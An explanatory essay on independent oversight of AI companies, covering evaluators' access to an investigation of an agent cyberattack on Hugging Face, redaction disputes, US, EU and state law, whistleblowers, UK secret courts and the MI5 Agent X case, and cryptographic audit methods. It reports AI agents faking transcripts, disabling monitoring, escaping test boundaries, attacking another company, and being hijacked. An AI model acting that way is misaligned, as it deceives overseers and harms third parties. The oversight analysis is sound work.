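About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

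The evaluators also could not search OpenAI's systems for evidence. They had to request it, and the most important records came late. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would have ended before OpenAI supplied this larger set.

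The investigators then checked how complete the larger set was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could do this check because they had records from both the board and the agents. It could not rule out tampering with both sets of records. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the investigators found were easy to spot.

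The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they gave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They had to rely on OpenAI for both the records and the tool that read them. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying about the transcripts but could not rule this out. It did make mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

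OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some figures and some information about how the main model was trained. It also limited quotations from the agents' written reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a redaction.

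Besides OpenAI's power to redact, METR's dependence on good relationships with AI companies influenced the report. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

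The evaluators' findings are probably sound on most of the questions they were allowed to ask, since they had the original transcripts and tested them for gaps. The effect of the pressure they described is harder to judge, because nobody outside can compare the published report with the one they would have written without that pressure.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

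Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

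Evaluators had already published their own terms on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted full editorial control and payment that did not depend on their findings. They also asked companies to bring in several organisations and let them explain any disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

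On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
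| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks and may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo's team that a manager had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say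 so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The information would then be a shallow secret, because readers would know that something was missing.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving evaluators access like an employee's. Critics thought it had gone back on that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had a say over which people and material assessors could reach. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements as a first step but pointed out that assessors could not read the company's internal messages. None of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to judge from a model's answers.

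### The companies' case for confidentiality

A valuable training method may fit into a few pages of notes, and a company cannot take it back once a rival has read it. Redacting the final report does not solve the problem, because an evaluator who has spent months inside a company remembers which experiments worked and which failed. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators will take this knowledge to a competitor. The measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

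AI companies also have security reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors. For example, a full account of how a safeguard fails could help someone get past it. Evaluators' systems may also be insecure. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners. Each additional organisation that receives a powerful model adds to the risk that it will escape or be stolen.

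Disclosure can also harm a company that is trying to be open. When California sued OpenAI in November, the complaint cited problems that OpenAI had reported, such as agents that disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that expects its findings to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to look for fewer problems. A Post Office manager gave a similar reason in 2010 for not reviewing the Horizon software.

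These are good reasons to keep a training method or a working attack out of a public report, but they do not justify letting a company veto an evaluator's conclusions. Cases are difficult when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, details of how OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack might help a competitor, but they might also help explain why the model misbehaved. If the evaluator reads such material and publishes only a conclusion, the public has to trust the evaluator. Technical methods of confidential checking can reduce the need for trust in some cases.

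### Evaluators who depend on the companies

That trust is harder to give when evaluators need something from the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. The evaluators' letter, however, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor. The report that thezvi cites says Goodfire turned the offer down, which could equally suggest that it values its independence.

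Nonprofits that take no fee have weaker financial ties to companies, but they still need access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. He found that its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while hoping to work there. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop companies from using future access to influence evaluators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt described a similar influence on their own report.

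Competition among evaluators may not help if the company chooses among them, because the least demanding one could win the work. Having someone else choose the evaluator, or preventing companies from refusing audits, would help more. A commentary in Fortune (2026) expressed hope that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would create a profession of independent AI auditors. The bill would give evaluators work that does not depend on a company's invitation, but it has not become law.

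### What the law requires

For now, most evaluation in the United States is voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in late September, commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work.

State laws go further, but mostly require companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

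Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July, and from 1 January 2028 developers above the same revenue threshold must commission an independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits will be annual, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will still hire their own auditors, so the auditors will still want to be hired again.

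The European Union has the strongest direct powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and restrict their market access. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time.

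The usefulness of a duty to report depends on which incidents it covers. The Hugging Face attack did not trigger California's reporting requirement because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents had attacked another company, but they did so during a test and nobody was hurt. Platformer noted that OpenAI published more detail than it had to.

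California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later tried to obtain more information through subpoenas. In his complaint against OpenAI, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta says the company answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

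### Models that stay inside the company

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Laws that focus on products may not cover such models. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Formal investigations may soon test that argument. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

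California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, covers internal use in one respect. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Officials can therefore learn how a company assesses its own risks, but outsiders cannot check that assessment against anything else.

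Nobody outside a company can ask about an internal model they have never heard of. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. An escape is more likely to be discovered than other kinds of misbehaviour because the victim has its own records. If a model sabotaged research inside the company, the company would hold all the evidence.

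Embedded evaluators could help most here, provided their agreements cover internal models and let them publish what they find. Transluce will be able to examine selected unreleased models at OpenAI, but the public will not see its results for models that stay internal.

### A government review with secret rules

The US government also reviews AI models before their release under Executive Order 14409, but the framework for the review is secret. Although outsiders know the review exists and can ask about it, they cannot tell what the reviewers look for or what counts as failing. They therefore cannot judge whether the government has been too strict or too lenient, or has favoured one company over another.

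Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the exact tests for dangerous biological or hacking skills could help people misuse the models, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the government can still publish which risks it considers, who decides and how often models have to be changed before release.

Earlier government tests show that some results can be made public. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI published this without giving instructions for repeating the attack, but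 as the company under review, it could choose what to include.

### Employees' freedom to speak

Employees can see what happens inside an AI company without an invitation, but confidentiality agreements may prevent them from telling anyone. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed an open letter about these restrictions. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quotes their argument that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

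They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously, to permit open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). An engineer who reported a legal experiment as dangerous might therefore have had no protection.

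Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options they had already received, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Under such clauses, a former employee who criticised the company could lose a large part of several years' pay.

SB 53 has since given some AI workers in California legal protection. As passed in 2025, it covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators or journalists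 as recipients.

That omission matters because evaluators learn a great deal from staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data it gave the evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on that investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

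OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence is not enough to tell who was right, and a company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks real trade secrets. But Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If they are right to worry, employees may give cautious answers even to an embedded evaluator who is free to ask any question.

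## Ways to check confidential records without publishing them

When staff are afraid to talk, outsiders depend more on documents, but organisations often have good reasons not to publish them. There are still ways to check a confidential record. A judge or an inspector can read it in private, an independent reviewer can remove the sensitive parts, or the organisation can release it years later. Mathematical methods can also show that nobody has altered a record, or that a decision followed a fixed rule, without revealing the contents.

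### Judges who read secret evidence

Before 2013, an English court hearing an ordinary claim for damages could keep intelligence secret only by excluding it from evidence. The judge then had to decide the case without it. If the excluded material contained the proof, the government might have to settle despite having a good defence, or a claimant might lose a good case.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 introduced the *closed material procedure*. The government gives its secret documents to the judge, who reads them and hears arguments about them without the public or the opposing party present. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the excluded party's interests. The special advocate can talk to that party before reading the secret documents, but afterwards needs permission to discuss anything in them. The public learns who won and as much of the reasoning as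 the judge can safely publish.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that almost none of the cases could have gone ahead properly without it. The procedure also helped some of the government's opponents. Campaigners who challenged arms exports to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal, and Ouseley thought their success depended on secret evidence they never saw.

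He also found the procedure slow and understaffed. In April 2024, 25 special advocates told the attorney general they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the defects, the Law Gazette reported. The government's annual reports on the procedure, meant to let outsiders monitor it, were also late. One appeared more than 18 months after the period it covered, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024).

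Judges are supposed to keep reviewing each decision to allow secret evidence, but Ouseley found that no judge had ever reversed one. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications to use such evidence, 16 approvals (some for earlier applications) and no reversals in the year to June 2025. Nobody applied for a reversal that year, so the lack of reversals does not show that judges refused to reconsider.

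### False answers about Agent X

Special advocates can ask searching questions, but they may have no way to test the answers. A BBC investigation found that an informant for MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, had abused two former partners and used his MI5 role to terrorise one of them. In early 2022 the attorney general sought an injunction to stop the BBC from identifying the man, whom the court called X.

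The High Court judgment *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025) recounts that MI5's head of communications told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone, in a series of conversations in June 2020, that X was an informant. An MI5 witness nevertheless stated that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied this to him. The disclosure affected how much of the case the court should hear in secret, because MI5 had less reason to withhold from the BBC something it had already told the BBC.

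The special advocates asked for notes of the conversations. The government's lawyers replied that there were none, and that MI5 would have made a record if it had confirmed X's role. The special advocates then sent 11 more questions, including whether the witness himself had spoken to De Simone. Eight days later, five days before the main hearing, the lawyers answered that MI5 had never made any notes and had no policy of doing so. Both statements appear to have been false, since MI5's policy required staff to write up every contact with the media, and the officer later said he had almost certainly made notes.

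De Simone could have corrected the account immediately, but this exchange took place in the secret part of the case. He did not know about it, and the special advocates could not simply ask him. The false evidence went uncorrected for nearly three years, until he produced notes and a recording.

The High Court said the lack of a record should have made MI5 less confident about what its officer had told the BBC. It advised that such evidence should in future come from the person who knows most about the matter, or at least name the people who supplied it.

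### Inspectors with security clearance

Inspectors can examine confidential records without waiting for a lawsuit. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks how MI5 and other public bodies use surveillance and informants. Its inspectors see secret files, but IPCO publishes only the findings it can safely release.

IPCO's private inspection in 2022 succeeded in finding significant failings in how MI5 had handled X, and MI5 had to change its procedures. But MI5 wrongly assured IPCO, more than once, that it had never confirmed X's role to the BBC. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further questions but did not.

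The judge and the inspectors also lacked each other's information. Two senior MI5 witnesses did not tell the court about IPCO's reports on the case, even in closed session, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

The choice of investigator also mattered. A lawyer appointed by the home secretary and MI5's director general concluded in 2025 that the officer had misremembered the conversations. The High Court found serious procedural defects in that review and in MI5's internal one, and asked for a new review under the commissioner. The new review found that the officer had known throughout what he had done, and that others in MI5 had known too.

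In November 2026 the court nevertheless decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, but it left open a criminal prosecution (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). One of the judges' reasons was that a fine would take money from the fight against terrorism. In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green replied that courts regularly fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. But he accepted that the court could not simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings. The overseers eventually learned what had happened, but the court has so far imposed no penalty.

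### Redactions that somebody else decides

An organisation that edits its own records can remove whatever embarrasses it. It is better for the organisation to propose cuts, with a reason for each, and for an independent reviewer who has the full document to decide. The published version should mark every cut and give the reason for it, such as protecting an informant, so that readers know something was withheld and can challenge the decision.

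In English closed material cases, the special advocate argues for disclosure, the government argues against it, and the judge decides. A short summary can replace a sensitive phrase. Several quotations in the 2025 judgment on Agent X contain a bracketed summary marked "GIST", so readers can see where the wording has changed.

Summaries need an independent check too. When the special advocates asked to see the secret version of the 2025 review, the government objected that the public version was already a fair and accurate account. MI5 handed over the secret version only after the judge indicated that he was likely to order it. No comparable reviewer checked the cuts OpenAI made to the outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

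Even a well-chosen redaction can reveal information. If a black bar has room for only one of two possible names, a reader can work out which name it hides. Using marks of a standard length avoids this.

### Publication after a delay

Another option is to publish the whole record later, when publication would do less harm, as the Federal Reserve does with its policy meeting transcripts after five years. Until then, the public has to trust whoever holds the record, and it may come out too late to help the people who needed it.

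Some people told Ouseley's review that a judge should reconsider secret judgments about every ten years and publish any whose release would no longer endanger national security. Ouseley disagreed because he thought losing parties would try to reopen their cases and the work of deciding what to release would bring little benefit. But a party who lost because of false evidence has a good reason to reopen a case, and Ouseley wrote two years before the BBC exposed the false evidence about X.

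A delay also gives an organisation time to lose or rewrite the record. Cryptography can make rewriting detectable.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A *hash function* is a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or a million pages. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

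An organisation makes a *hash commitment* by publishing a hash of a document while keeping the document itself private. If it later shows the document to a judge or the public, they can recalculate the hash. If the result matches the published hash, nobody has altered the document since the hash was published.

Until then the contents stay hidden, unless someone can guess them. Suppose the document records only how many days an officer was suspended, from 0 to 30. An outsider could calculate all 31 possible hashes and see which one matches. To prevent this, the organisation adds a long random number to the document before calculating the hash, and later reveals both.

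A dishonest organisation can also prepare several versions of a record. A forecaster who publishes one hash for "prices will rise" and another for "prices will fall" can later reveal only the prediction that came true. Outsiders therefore need to know how many hashes the forecaster published.

Commitments are useful for decisions that involve chance. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) discusses the US visa lottery. An official could rerun the draw until a friend won, and a computer can try millions of draws in minutes. To prevent this, the government could choose a secret random number and publish the number's hash before the draw. After applications close, it could roll dice in public and combine the result with the secret number to pick the winners. The hash stops officials from changing their number, and the dice stop them from predicting the winners.

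### Logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary audit log is another file, as Kroll and colleagues point out, so someone with enough access can rewrite it. Building the log as a *Merkle tree* makes this detectable. The computer calculates a hash for each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and calculates a new hash for each pair. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. The organisation publishes the root, and changing any entry afterwards would produce a different one.

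Suppose someone wants to check that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries. She needs the entry itself and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. From these she can calculate the root and compare it with the published one. Each time the log doubles in size, she needs one more hash, so checking one entry among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, and she learns nothing useful about the other entries from them.

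A police review board could give each complainant the hashes for their complaint as a receipt. If the complaint later disappeared from the log, the complainant could use the receipt and the published root to prove that it had been there.

Merkle trees already protect logs with billions of entries. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers then designed *Certificate Transparency*, which uses Merkle trees to protect public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found in the logs that a company owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

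Certificate Transparency works well partly because Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to record it.

A dishonest operator could still show one version of a log to the public and another to a victim. The two versions would have different roots, but somebody would have to compare the roots to detect the deception. Google was able to search the certificate logs for wrongdoing because certificates are public documents. An organisation with confidential records would put only their hashes in a public log, so outsiders could not search it in the same way.

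### Splitting the key to a sealed record

Some records should stay sealed unless more than one party agrees to open them. For example, an evaluator could encrypt the full version of a report on an AI company and divide the key among the evaluator, the company and a judge, so that any two of them together could open it.

Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The evaluator picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. This is called working modulo 11. The three parties receive these shares:

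| Party | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Company | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Judge | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two shares determine the line. If the company and the evaluator combine theirs, they can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from the evaluator's share gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Someone who has only the share 10 knows that the key plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any of the other nine values, all equally likely. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits so that nobody can try every key.

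The basic method does not detect a false share. If the company gave 3 instead of 2, the calculation would produce a key of 6, and the record would not open. More elaborate versions let the parties check one another's shares.

People also sometimes lose their shares of a key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study such methods, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to read the result. One trustee lost his share, so the association had to cancel the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes. It then decided to require only two of the three shares, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

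Letting any two of three trustees open a record, instead of requiring all three, makes the system less likely to fail but makes collusion easier. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing their part, the chance of failure falls from about 3% to about 0.03%. But if each trustee also has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough of them are corrupt to open the record secretly rises from one in a million to about 300 in a million.

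### Proving that a calculation followed the rules

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a colleague wants to prove that they differ in colour without saying which is red. She puts them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident the balls differ, but she still does not know which is red.

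Kroll and colleagues wanted people affected by an automated decision to be able to check that the organisation had applied the same rule to everyone, and had fixed the rule before it knew who they were. A benefits agency, for example, could commit to its rule by publishing a cryptographic hash of it before taking applications. With each decision, the agency would supply a proof that the committed rule, applied to the claimant's data, gave that result. The claimant could check the proof without seeing the rule.

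*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that has to prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, while keeping the model's parameters secret. The proof does not show that the data were true, so it would still be valid if the bank had entered the wrong income for a customer.

The main obstacle to using such proofs for AI is the amount of computation they require. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that researchers have produced them for some neural networks, but that they remain impractical for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

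### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer. It offers weaker guarantees than a mathematical proof but can run larger models. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the running software with a secret key from the manufacturer. Before sending any data, each party checks that this hash matches that of the software it approved.

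Enclaves could let people test an AI model without revealing their questions to the company that owns it. If testers use the company's ordinary service, the company can see the questions, which may end up in its training data and make later scores meaningless. Testers could avoid this by running their own copy of the model, but companies rarely agree to provide one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for secure audits protect only the company's secrets. Some schemes based on zero-knowledge proofs even assume that the company can see the whole audit.

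In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, tested an enclave that kept both sides' material private. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. But it used only GPT-2, a model that had been freely available for years, and five rows of a biology dataset.

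*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic trial, the first to protect both a company's advanced private model and another organisation's private test. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, supplied questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve that no model had processed. Everything ran in an enclave with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and judged the answers, and Google kept its model. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

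Encryption should slow the computer by less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from the trial. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews were the main bottleneck.

The two sides may also want to hide parts of their software. They can do this in the enclave if the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. But Google's model relied on private code that would have taken too much work to rewrite using only those operations, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the cloud computers, and a Google service signed and verified the report on what software was running.

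AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than an ideal design would require, and many of the paper's authors work for Google. The trial still made it much harder for the questions to leak by accident. Larger models will need many linked enclaves, which the researchers have not yet tried. An enclave also becomes unsafe if someone extracts the chip's secret key.

### Missing records and bad rules

The main objection to these technical methods is that they cannot reveal what nobody recorded. If MI5 had kept all its files in a Merkle log, the special advocates could have confirmed that nobody had altered them, but they would still have found no note of the conversations with De Simone unless the officer had filed one.

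Requiring a log receipt before an action can go ahead would help. A bank could refuse to pay an invoice without one, much as browsers reject certificates that lack promises from log operators to log them. This works for invoices because the supplier wants to be paid, but not for a telephone call that an official doesn't want recorded. The best check in that case is a record that someone else keeps, such as De Simone's recording.

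A valid proof can also show that an organisation followed a bad rule. The bank in the earlier example could prove that it had applied its approved model to every customer even if the model rejected almost everyone from one district. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary on Balkinization of work by Kroll and colleagues, suggests deciding in advance which facts must always hold and designing the system so that overseers can check them. For example, the bank might have to prove that its model never uses a customer's race. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied that such constraints cannot guarantee fairness, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. A model that ignores race may still use customers' addresses, which can be closely correlated with race.

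Checking results can reveal such bias without exposing individual customers. The bank could publish how many people it approved in each group, after adding a small random amount to each figure to hide any one person's data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits and found that figures protected this way can still measure disparities accurately. Artificial records designed to resemble the real ones tended to hide the disparities, as did incomplete data. Group figures don't show why a gap exists. To investigate the cause, Zaccour and colleagues recommend secure systems in which auditors can analyse complete individual records without taking them away.
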